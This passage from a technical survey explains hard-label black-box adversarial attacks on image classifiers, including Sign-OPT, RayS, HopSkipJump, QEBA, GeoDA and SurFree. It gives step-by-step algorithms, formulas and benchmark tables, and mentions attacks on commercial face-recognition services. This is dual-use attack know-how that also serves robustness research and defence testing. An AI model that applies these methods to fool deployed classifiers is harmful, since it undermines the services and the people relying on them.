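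Opt-Attack doesn't need the model itself to have a gradient. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* also tested it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no tests. Against one such model that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly, Opt-Attack found adversarial images at an average L2 distance of 0.61 after 5,125 queries and 0.55 after 32,230. These distances were about half the distance it found for a neural network on the same dataset.

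### One query per trial direction

An attacker can improve a direction without knowing exactly how long each alternative is. It is enough to know whether the alternative is longer or shorter than the current distance, and Sign-OPT finds this out with one query. It goes the current distance g(θ) in a slightly altered direction and queries the image

x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + εu) / ‖θ + εu‖,

where ε is small. If the image is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction. If it has the original label, the boundary is normally farther away.

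In the flat-boundary example, a ray at 30° to the shortest route reaches the boundary after 1.155 units. At 29°, the boundary is 1.143 units away, so a query at 1.155 units lands beyond it and returns a wrong label. At 31°, it is 1.167 units away, so a query at the same distance falls short and returns the original label.

Sign-OPT records −1 for a shorter distance and +1 for a longer one. With Q trial directions u₁ to u_Q, its estimate and update are

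ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q,

θ ← θ − ηĝ.

The update adds the trial directions that shortened the distance and subtracts those that lengthened it. The attack then measures g once in the new direction by binary search, because the next round of queries has to start from the correct distance.

Opt-Attack needs about 200 queries to test 20 trial directions, while Sign-OPT needs 20. Both also use queries to measure the current distance and choose the step size. Because Sign-OPT needs fewer queries per direction, Cheng and colleagues tried more directions, setting their number, Q, to 200 in the main experiments.

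The sign leaves out how much the distance changed, so a trial direction that changes it a lot counts as much as one that barely changes it. Ma and colleagues calculated that when the Q trial directions are at right angles to one another and the number of coordinates d is large, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(2Q/(πd)). Exact slopes for the same directions would give about √(Q/d). Using signs gives about 80% of that cosine with roughly a tenth of the queries.

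Suppose an attacker spends 200 queries on trial directions for an ImageNet image, enough to measure either 20 exact slopes or 200 signs. The slopes give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.012, and the signs give one with a cosine of about 0.029. Both estimates are nearly at right angles to the gradient, but the second is about 2.5 times better aligned. The progress from a well-chosen step on a smooth function grows with the square of this cosine, so Sign-OPT should make about 6.4 times as much progress per query spent on trial directions. This fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

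"Sign-OPT: A Query-Efficient Hard-Label Adversarial Attack" also introduces SVM-OPT, which combines the answers in a more elaborate way by looking for the shortest vector that agrees with all the signs by a fixed margin. It performed about as well as Sign-OPT, so Sign-OPT's simpler method of adding up the trial directions already used the answers well.

### What Sign-OPT achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images against ResNet-50. The table shows the L2 distance at three query budgets and, in brackets, the share of images for which the attack got below 3.0. A distance of 3.0 corresponds to a typical change of about two grey levels per coordinate.

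| Query budget | Boundary Attack | Opt-Attack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 209.63 (0%) | 83.85 (2%) | 23.19 (8%) |
| 30,000 | 17.40 (16.6%) | 16.77 (14%) | 2.99 (50%) |
| 160,000 | 4.62 (41.6%) | 4.27 (34%) | 1.21 (90%) |

Sign-OPT did better with 30,000 queries than Opt-Attack did with 160,000. With 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT even beat the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack, which reached a distance of 1.51 and succeeded on 80% of the images.

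The lead over the Boundary Attack is less certain. Its distance of 17.40 after 30,000 queries is far worse than the median of 2.71 that the HopSkipJumpAttack paper reports for it after 20,000. Different images and settings may explain part of the gap. The type of average may also matter, since Cheng and colleagues call their ImageNet distances averages in one place and medians in another. The comparison with Opt-Attack is more reliable, because the two papers share three authors and report similar results for that attack.

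Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack used a comparable number of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. Ma and colleagues later wrote that ray-search attacks had received less attention because they had not outperformed attacks that move along the boundary.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Opt-Attack's search provably converges if g is smooth, meaning that a small turn of θ changes the gradient of g by at most a constant L times the size of the turn. The proof also requires the attacker to measure g accurately and keep β at or below δ/(dL), where δ is the gradient length the attacker is willing to accept. The number of steps then grows at most in proportion to d/δ². Once the gradient is small, slight turns no longer help much, but a completely different direction might still be better.

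The experiments may not have met even the condition on β. If δ and L were both 1, β could be at most about 0.000007 for an ImageNet image, but Opt-Attack used 0.005.

The 2018 preprint of *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* claimed convergence "as long as the boundary is smooth", while the published version requires g to be smooth. A smooth boundary does not guarantee a smooth g. Suppose the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the original. A ray aimed at the centre reaches the disc after 1 unit. At 29° to that line, the distance is 1.50, and at 30° the ray just touches the disc after 1.73 units. At any larger angle the ray misses the disc, so g jumps to infinity.

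Real image networks don't exactly meet the smoothness condition either. ResNet-50 uses ReLU functions, which bend sharply at zero, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The slope of g can change abruptly where a ray crosses from one piece to the next. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* describes g as "usually continuous" and illustrates this with two-dimensional examples, but continuity is a weaker condition than the theorem's because a continuous function can have kinks. The attacks can still make progress wherever g is roughly smooth over the length of a step, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how many queries they need on such a network.

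Sign-OPT's theorem assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient has a bounded length, and that the errors in the gradient estimate are symmetric around a single peak. After T steps, the expected gradient length is then at most of the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

More steps reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. For an ImageNet image and Q = 200, the second term is about 10,600, ignoring constants. Reducing it to 1 would take about 23 billion trial directions per step, so the theorem does little to explain why 200 are enough in practice.

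### RayS tries only plus and minus

Opt-Attack and Sign-OPT were mainly L2 attacks. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, which made it harder to minimise directly, so Opt-Attack used a smooth substitute that penalises each coordinate that exceeds the size limit. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, Opt-Attack stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.15 for 90% of 50 images. It used an average of 310,952 queries, with a maximum of 1,000,000 allowed.

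Chen and Gu's RayS attack searches only directions in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, because changing every coordinate by the full permitted amount doesn't increase the L∞ norm. An image with d coordinates has 2ᵈ such directions, far too many to test one by one, so RayS keeps the best direction found so far and flips blocks of its signs to try to improve it.

1. **Start.** Set every sign to +1.
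2. **Flip a block.** Reverse all the signs in one block of the current best direction. The first block is the whole image, followed by the two halves, the four quarters, and so on down to single coordinates.
3. **Check once.** Query the flipped direction at the best distance found so far. If the image has the original label, discard the flip.
4. **Measure.** If the image is adversarial, find the new, shorter distance with a binary search, and keep the flip.

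The check in step 3 is the same comparison that Sign-OPT makes. Sign-OPT combines many answers into an estimate of the slope, whereas RayS immediately accepts or discards each change. RayS runs a binary search only when the new direction passes the check, and it has no step size to tune. The paper's pseudocode swaps the two outcomes of the binary search, so that part is worth verifying when implementing it.

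Suppose an image has four coordinates, and changing them by a, b, c and d changes the label when 3a + b − 2c − d reaches 0.7. In the direction (+1, +1, +1, +1), the sum grows by 1 per unit of change, so the boundary is at 0.7. Flipping the signs of the first half gives (−1, −1, +1, +1). The sum falls in this direction, so RayS discards the flip after one query. Flipping the second half instead gives (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the sum grows by 7 per unit. The query at 0.7 is therefore adversarial, and the binary search finds the boundary at 0.1.

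The search is quick in this example because neighbouring coordinates need the same sign. Earlier work on score-based attacks had found that the gradients of neighbouring pixels are often similar in real images too, which is why Chen and Gu start with large blocks. If neighbouring signs were unrelated, flipping a large block would usually combine helpful changes with harmful ones.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS reaches a direction that no single sign flip can improve, and their proof doesn't require g to be smooth. Flipping two signs together might still improve the direction. The Pointwise Attack can get stuck in a similar way, when no single pixel can be restored. Confirming that no single flip helps takes one query per coordinate, or 150,528 for an ImageNet image, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that stop after 10,000 queries.

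### How well RayS worked

Chen and Gu ran untargeted attacks against two networks of that time, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each. The attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image and change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (the L∞ limit), about 13 grey levels. The median query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 median queries | Inception-v3 success | Inception-v3 median queries |
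|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Attack | 14.2% | 655.5 | 21.9% | 1,674 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 39.9% | 1,625 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 19.9% | 183 | 23.7% | 362 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 98.9% | 370 |

HopSkipJumpAttack has a lower median query count than RayS on both networks, but it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the images, probably the easiest ones. Including its failures would raise its median above 10,000.

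On ResNet-50, the typical successful attack never used small blocks. Testing every block from the whole image down to 128 parts takes at least 255 queries, so an attack that succeeds after 296 queries has used no block smaller than about 588 coordinates, or 0.4% of the image. Patterns this coarse were enough to change the label for half of the successfully attacked images.

These counts aren't comparable with the 30,000 queries that Sign-OPT used in the L2 experiment. Changing every coordinate of an ImageNet image by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19.4, more than six times the limit of 3.0 in that experiment. Chen and Gu also acknowledge that Sign-OPT was designed for the L2 norm, so its weak results here don't contradict the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues note that RayS supports only untargeted L∞ attacks, so its advantage is limited to that task.

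### Testing defences with RayS

Chen and Gu also attacked five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial images. They used an L∞ limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table compares the networks' accuracy under RayS with their accuracy under two white-box attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within the limit, and the CW version does the same with a different loss function. Both took 100 steps. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

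| Defence | PGD | CW | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

The white-box attacks were slightly stronger against the first two defences, as expected given their access to gradients. RayS was much stronger against the other three, although it used only labels. Adversarial interpolation would have looked like the best of the five defences if tested only with PGD, but it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training under RayS.

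Chen and Gu suggest that the loss functions made the white-box attacks less effective. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Two images can therefore have the same loss even if one is close to being misclassified because one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, while the other has that probability spread over many classes. RayS compares distances to the decision boundary instead, so a lower value always means a smaller adversarial perturbation.

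## 2018 to 2020: estimating which way the boundary faces

Opt-Attack, Sign-OPT and RayS compare rays that start at the original image. Other attacks from the same years work from a point on the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, and are designed to get more information from each query. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but drew better proposals for it. HopSkipJumpAttack (HopSkipJump for short) replaced the walk. It combines the labels from many queries to estimate the boundary normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, and then moves in the estimated direction.

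On large images, an estimate from 100 queries is almost perpendicular to the true normal. QEBA, qFool and GeoDA, three attacks from 2019 and 2020, estimate the normal in nearly the same way but try to make the estimate more accurate or use it better.

### Better proposals for the random walk

The Boundary Attack chooses the direction of its sideways steps uniformly at random. Brunner and colleagues' Biased Boundary Attack uses three sources of information to favour steps that are more likely to succeed.

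The attack by Brunner and colleagues draws its steps from Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics in which neighbouring pixels change together. They expected these low-frequency patterns to work better because many defences filter out fine-grained noise. The attack then applies a mask by multiplying each coordinate of the step by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original, and rescales the step to its previous length. This concentrates the changes where the two images still differ, since the attack would later have to undo any changes made where they already agree.

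The third source is the gradient of a surrogate model, a model the attacker owns. The attack removes the part of this gradient that points towards or away from the original and mixes the rest with the random step:

step = (1 − w) · random direction + w · surrogate direction.

Brunner and colleagues found that values of w up to 0.5 generally worked well. If the surrogate is misleading, the random part still lets the attack make progress, but more slowly.

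They tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v3. An attack succeeded if its L2 distance fell below 25.89, a typical change of 13 grey levels in these larger images (299 × 299 pixels).

| Sources used | Success after 5,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% |
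| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

Perlin noise helped most by itself and worked especially well with the mask. The Biased Boundary Attack reached 80% without any surrogate, so the table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' objection that the attack relies on the surrogate resembling the attacked model.

The surrogate in this test was weak. When Brunner and colleagues attacked it directly and transferred the results, only 9% of attacks succeeded. They used stronger surrogates in a 2018 competition with 64 × 64 images and 1,000 queries per image. There, Perlin noise reduced the median L2 distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogates reduced it to 9.5.

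Like the original, the Biased Boundary Attack uses rejected proposals only to adjust its step sizes.

### HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump also uses the rejected proposals to estimate the normal. Let x be the current image, D its distance from the original, and t the current round number.

1. **Start.** For an untargeted attack, blend the original with random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take an image of the target class.
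2. **Go to the boundary.** Run a binary search on the straight line to the original, and keep the adversarial end of the last interval.
3. **Probe.** Draw B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1. Query x + δu_b for each of them, where δ is a small distance. Record φ_b = +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it isn't.
4. **Estimate the normal.** Multiply each direction by its outcome and take the average.
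5. **Step.** Move from x along the estimate by a distance of D/√t. If the result isn't adversarial, halve the step until it is. Then return to step 2.

The basic estimate in step 4 is

v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b.

Probes that reverted to the original label point against the normal, so multiplying by −1 reverses them. The components along the normal then add up, while the sideways components point in random directions and partly cancel. Sign-OPT sums its trial directions in the same way, but it tests whether each one shortens a ray from the original input.

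Step 5 first moves the image farther from the original so that the binary search that follows can bring it closer than before. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit from the original, and the current image lies on it at a distance of 2 units, which means it is offset sideways by 1.73 units. A step of 2 units along the exact normal takes the image to 3 units from the original in that direction and leaves the sideways offset unchanged. On the straight line back to the original, both distances shrink in proportion, so the line crosses the boundary at a sideways offset of only 0.58 units, which is 1.15 units from the original.

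Chen and colleagues proved that such steps converge to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Their proof assumes an exact normal and a step of D/t^q with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. HopSkipJump only estimates the normal and uses q = 1/2, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but doesn't apply to it.

### How long the probes should be

Binary search always leaves the image slightly inside the adversarial region, so very short probes would all return the same label. If the probes are too long, the boundary may curve noticeably over their length, and their labels no longer show which way it faces at the current point.

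HopSkipJump sets the probe length to δ = D/d, where d is the number of coordinates and D is the distance from the original just before the binary search. The search stops when the remaining interval is 1/d^1.5 of the line, so the image is at most D/d^1.5 from the boundary. A random probe typically has a component of δ/√d along the normal, which is also D/d^1.5. The probes are therefore just long enough to land on both sides. For an ImageNet image, each binary search takes 26 queries, which is few compared with the 100 or more probes in each round.

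### Why the attack subtracts the mean outcome

Because the image lies slightly inside the adversarial region, usually more than half of the probes stay adversarial. Suppose 84 out of 100 do. The mean outcome φ̄ is then (84 − 16)/100 = 0.68. The basic estimate contains 0.68 times the plain average of all the probe directions, which is only noise because the attacker drew them without knowing anything about the boundary. HopSkipJump removes this noise by subtracting the mean:

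v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b.

In the example, subtracting the mean gives the 84 common outcomes a weight of 0.32 and the 16 rare ones a weight of −1.68. This removes about 46% of the variance, which makes the estimate's cosine with the true normal about 36% larger. With an even split, the mean is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing.

The attack uses 100√t probes in round t, so that later estimates are less noisy. An attacker with 20,000 queries can complete roughly 42 rounds, and the number of probes per round rises from 100 in the first to about 650 in the last.

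### How HopSkipJump compared with the Boundary Attack

Chen and colleagues also ran Opt-Attack and HopSkipJump in their ImageNet test of the Boundary Attack. The table gives the median L2 distances.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt-Attack | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
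| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt-Attack | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, its untargeted perturbations changed a typical coordinate by about half a grey level, and its targeted ones by about seven.

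HopSkipJump's final advantage was smaller on small images. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, it was far ahead after 1,000 queries, with a median distance of 2.46 against 6.14, but after 20,000 queries the two attacks were almost level, at 1.48 and 1.50.

### Why input size matters

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of coordinates. Suppose the boundary is flat, the current image lies on it, and n is its unit normal. A probe u_b is adversarial if its component along the normal, u_b · n, is positive. Multiplying the probe by its outcome turns this component into its absolute value, |u_b · n|.

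In d dimensions, one component of a random direction is approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). The estimate therefore has a component of about √(2/(πd)) along the normal, however many probes the attacker uses.

More probes help by making the rest of the estimate smaller. As long as B is far below d, random probes are nearly at right angles to one another. The sum of B such directions has a length of about √B, so their average has a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal is the component along the normal divided by this length:

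cosine ≈ √(2/(πd)) ÷ (1/√B) = √(2B/(πd)).

Ma and colleagues derived the same expression for Sign-OPT, with Q in place of B. With B = 100, the cosine is about 0.02 for an ImageNet image (d = 150,528), an angle of nearly 89°, and about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072).

Chen and colleagues proved that, at a point on the boundary, the average of their estimate over all possible draws of the probes points exactly along the normal as δ approaches zero. An estimate from a single draw of 100 probes has no systematic error in that limit, but it is very noisy.

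The number of probes needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to the number of coordinates. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,400 probes for an ImageNet image, but would take only about 150 if the attacker could search a space with 9,408 dimensions.

### QEBA searches fewer dimensions

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) follows HopSkipJump but draws its probes from a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. If this subspace contained the whole normal, 100 probes would give a cosine of about 0.08 between the estimate and the normal, instead of 0.02 in the full space.

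They tried three subspaces:

- QEBA-S draws a random colour pattern of 56 × 56 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. Like the large blocks in RayS, this relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients.
- QEBA-F uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and draws random amounts of the lowest frequencies only.
- QEBA-I computes gradients on five surrogate models for many images and uses principal component analysis to find the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation.

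The normal usually lies partly outside the subspace. Let ρ be the length of the part inside it, where 1 means all of the normal and 0 means none. For a subspace with n dimensions, the cosine becomes about

ρ · √(2B/(πn)).

Li and colleagues report that ρ can reach 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. For 100 probes, the formula then gives a cosine of about 0.04. Their paper gives "around 0.06", but even the largest constant their theorem allows would give only 0.05. A cosine of 0.04 is still twice the value for the full space, where the attacker would need 400 probes to reach 0.04.

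A random subspace of this size captures about √(1/16) = 0.25 of the normal's length. This loss cancels the gain from having fewer dimensions, so the cosine stays at 0.02. A subspace therefore helps only if it captures more of the normal than a random one would.

Probes inside the subspace also cannot measure the part of the normal outside it, so the cosine can never exceed ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the estimate stays at least 60° from the true normal, however many probes are used. An estimate in the full space has no such limit, but it would need about 59,000 probes at a single point to become more accurate than the one in the subspace. The subspace estimate is therefore the better choice with a few hundred probes per round.

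Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images against ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50. The table shows success rates for two limits on the mean squared distance. The limit of 0.001 corresponds to a typical change of eight grey levels, and 0.0001 to about 2.5.

| Limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
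| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

QEBA did about as well with 10,000 queries as HopSkipJump did with 20,000. This saving is smaller than the factor of four the formula gives for ρ = 0.5, but the formula describes one estimate on a flat boundary rather than a whole attack. The differences between the three subspaces are mostly too small to matter, since each image pair accounts for two percentage points. QEBA-I needed surrogate models and did no better than simple smooth patterns. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 images were too few to find the best directions in a space this large.

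Attacking a real service adds a rounding problem. At a distance of 10 from the original, HopSkipJump's probes change a typical ImageNet coordinate by about 0.0000002, which an ordinary 8-bit image can't store because one grey level is about 0.004. For their attacks on commercial face-recognition services, Li and colleagues rounded each probe before sending it and used the rounded change in the average. This corrects the estimate, but the probes must still be large enough to change some pixels after rounding.

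### qFool starts again from the original

HopSkipJump uses the estimated normal to step from the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the attacker can use the normal more directly, because it is the same everywhere and gives the shortest route from the original image to the boundary. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) built qFool on this idea in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, relying on earlier findings that the boundaries of image networks curve only slightly near adversarial images.

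For an untargeted attack, qFool adds random noise to the original until the label changes, then uses a binary search to find a boundary point between the original and the noisy version. It estimates the normal at that point from the ±1 outcomes of random probes. It then uses another binary search to find where a line from the original in the estimated direction crosses the boundary, and estimates the normal again at that crossing. Unlike HopSkipJump, qFool adjusts the length of its probes so that about half of them are adversarial.

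If the boundary is flat, moving along an estimated direction whose cosine with the boundary's normal is c gives a perturbation 1/c times as long as necessary, as with Opt-Attack's rays. For an ImageNet image, this factor is about 49 when the estimate uses 100 probes and about 5 when it uses 10,000.

Liu and colleagues compared qFool with the Boundary Attack at about 10,000 queries. On VGG-19, qFool's median squared distance per coordinate was 1.16 × 10⁻⁵, against 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ for the Boundary Attack, so its perturbations were about a sixth as long. On ResNet-50, they were about 30% as long. Drawing probes from a low-frequency subspace shortened qFool's perturbations by another 27% on VGG-19 and 37% on ResNet-50.

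The same experiment roughly tests the assumption that the boundary is flat. On VGG-19, qFool's perturbations without the subspace were about seven times as long as those of the best white-box attack in the comparison, not far from the factor of 5 expected for a flat boundary. On ResNet-50, they were about 25 times as long. Curvature may account for some of this gap, since the normal at a distant point on a curved boundary is a poor guide to the shortest route.

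A closer boundary point makes the assumption more accurate, so qFool repeats the process. It adds probes in batches and moves to the next round when another batch no longer shortens the perturbation enough. With 10,000 queries, it never took more than four rounds, and most of the queries went into the last one. An attacker can send all the probes of a round at the same time, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for answers in each of about 500 successive iterations.

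In a targeted attack, the starting image can be so far from the original that the boundary between them isn't roughly flat. In that case, qFool takes a small step from the boundary point along the estimated normal, then searches along the line from the original to the new position, much as HopSkipJump does. qFool was well ahead of the Boundary Attack in the first several thousand queries, but the Boundary Attack had caught up by 100,000.

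### GeoDA plans how to spend the queries

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, kept qFool's method of following the estimated normal from the original and worked out how many probes to use in each round. (GeoDA and HopSkipJump also have versions for other norms.)

They proved that with exact normals, the distance converges to the smallest possible L2 distance as long as the boundary doesn't curve too sharply. Each round multiplies the remaining excess by a factor λ below 1. Noisy estimates add an error in every round, but later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones by the same factor. An inaccurate estimate therefore does little harm early on and much more at the end. To minimise the total error, the attacker should increase the number of probes from each round to the next by a factor of

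λ^(−2/3).

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trying different values on ten separate images. The first round uses 70 probes, and each later round uses about 41% more than the one before. A budget of 20,000 queries allows 14 rounds, the last with about 5,900 probes. The cosine of the final estimate is about 0.16 by the formula above, compared with 0.05 for the last round of HopSkipJump at the same budget. Spending the whole budget on one round worked worst, because even an exact normal at a distant point doesn't correct for the curvature.

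The table gives the median L2 distances of untargeted attacks on 350 ImageNet images against ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

GeoDA found the smallest perturbations at every query budget, though its lead over qFool was small after 20,000 queries. The distances are hard to compare with those in other papers. HopSkipJump reached 1.85 here but 0.84 in Chen and colleagues' own test with the same number of queries, and 0.84 is lower than any distance in this table. The two experiments used different images, so the table is better evidence for the ranking of the attacks than for the size of their perturbations.

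Restricting the probes to low frequencies shortened GeoDA's perturbations by 31% after 1,000 queries but by only 5% after 20,000. This is the pattern to expect if the boundary's normal lies partly outside the low-frequency subspace. With few probes, most of the error in the estimated normal is random noise, which a smaller space reduces. The part of the normal outside the subspace matters more as the number of probes grows.

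GeoDA can also use a surrogate model. The attacker computes the normal on the surrogate and draws probes that vary more along that direction. In a test with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, this made the estimates considerably more accurate.

All these attacks use most of their queries to probe around one point, and the image doesn't move until a round is complete. This is especially inefficient at the start of a targeted attack, when the image is still far from the original. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images against ResNet-50. The median L2 distance was 92.8 after 100 queries and still 88.2 after 400. By then, the attack had completed only two full rounds, and in each its estimate of the boundary's normal was almost perpendicular to the true one.

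## 2020 to 2023: using the boundary's shape to work within 1,000 queries

An attacker with 1,000 queries can complete only about five rounds of HopSkipJump on an ImageNet image, and the perturbation doesn't shrink while the attack estimates the boundary's normal in each round. In *SurFree* (2020), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer plotted perturbation size against the number of queries and found long plateaus for HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA. They argued that using fewer queries for each estimate wouldn't slow HopSkipJump down overall, because less accurate estimates give smaller but more frequent improvements. Their attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate the normal and tries many directions instead.

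SurFree and three later attacks (Tangent Attack, Triangle Attack and CGBA) search in two-dimensional planes. Each plane contains the original and the current adversarial image, so the attacker has to choose only one more direction. SurFree and Triangle Attack choose it at random, while Tangent Attack and CGBA use an estimate of the boundary's normal. If the boundary is flat, it crosses the plane in a straight line, and the attacker looks for the point on that line nearest to the original.

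### The semicircle search

Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the line x = 3, and everything to the right of it is adversarial. The current boundary point is (3, 4), which is 5 units from the original. The boundary point nearest to the original is (3, 0), which is 3 units away, but the attacker doesn't know which way the boundary runs.

The attacker draws a circle whose diameter joins the original and the current boundary point. The circle crosses the boundary at (3, 4) and again at (3, 0). The second crossing must be the boundary point nearest the original, because lines from any other point on a circle to the two ends of a diameter meet at a right angle. At the second crossing, one of these lines runs along the boundary, so the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary.

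A point on the circle at an angle θ from the line to (3, 4) is 5 cos θ units from the original, so the points get closer to the original as θ increases. They are adversarial up to 53.1°, where the circle reaches (3, 0), but not beyond it, so the attacker can run a binary search over the angle.

| Query | Angle | Point | Distance | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | (3.50, 0.50) | 3.54 | Yes |
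| 2 | 67.5° | (1.85, −0.47) | 1.91 | No |
| 3 | 56.3° | (2.77, −0.15) | 2.78 | No |
| 4 | 50.6° | (3.17, 0.14) | 3.17 | Yes |
| 5 | 53.4° | (2.98, −0.02) | 2.98 | No |
| 6 | 52.0° | (3.08, 0.06) | 3.08 | Yes |

Six queries reduce the distance from 5 to 3.08, and further queries bring it as close to 3 as the attacker wants. The attacker also has to find out which half of the circle to search, because only one half contains closer adversarial points.

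How much a plane helps depends on its second direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original to the current point. Let s be the component along the normal of a second direction at right angles to that line. On a flat boundary, the semicircle search increases the cosine from c to

√(c² + s²),

and the distance shrinks by the same factor. In the example, c is 0.6 and s is 0.8, so a single plane is enough. For a random direction in the full space of an ImageNet image, s is typically only 1/388. If c is 0.1, searching that plane shortens the perturbation by 0.03%.

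### SurFree chooses planes at random

SurFree assumes that the boundary is flat and repeats the semicircle search in one random plane after another.

1. **Draw a direction.** Choose random values for half of the image's frequency coefficients, mostly the low ones, and convert them to a pixel pattern. SurFree computes the frequencies separately for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does. It makes the random values larger where the original already has strong patterns, which help to hide the change.
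2. **Avoid repetition.** Remove any part of the direction that points along the line to the current image or along the last 100 directions.
3. **Find the side.** Query points on the circle at 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10°, and stop at the first adversarial one. If all six fail, discard the direction and reduce the largest test angle by 2%.
4. **Refine.** Run a binary search between the successful angle and the next larger one, with at most ten queries.

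SurFree chooses these test angles conservatively at first. In the worked example, the query at 30° would succeed and the attack would search only up to 40°, so the distance would fall to 3.83 rather than 3 before SurFree moved to another plane.

Maho and colleagues proved that the attack reaches the nearest point on a flat boundary if it goes through a complete set of mutually perpendicular directions. An ImageNet image has more than 150,000 such directions, but 1,000 queries are enough for only about 150. The attack therefore depends on choosing better directions than random ones.

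They compared SurFree with three attacks that estimate normals, using 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-18. All attacks started from the same adversarial images. The table shows the share of untargeted attacks that reached an L2 distance of 10 or less.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
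| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

SurFree's lead was largest at the smallest query budget. QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 queries the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree.

Much of SurFree's advantage comes from how it draws its directions. When it drew random directions in pixel space, where HopSkipJump also searched, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.20, compared with 10.22 for the version in the table. When it computed frequencies over the whole image, as QEBA and GeoDA did, it led for only about the first 800 queries.

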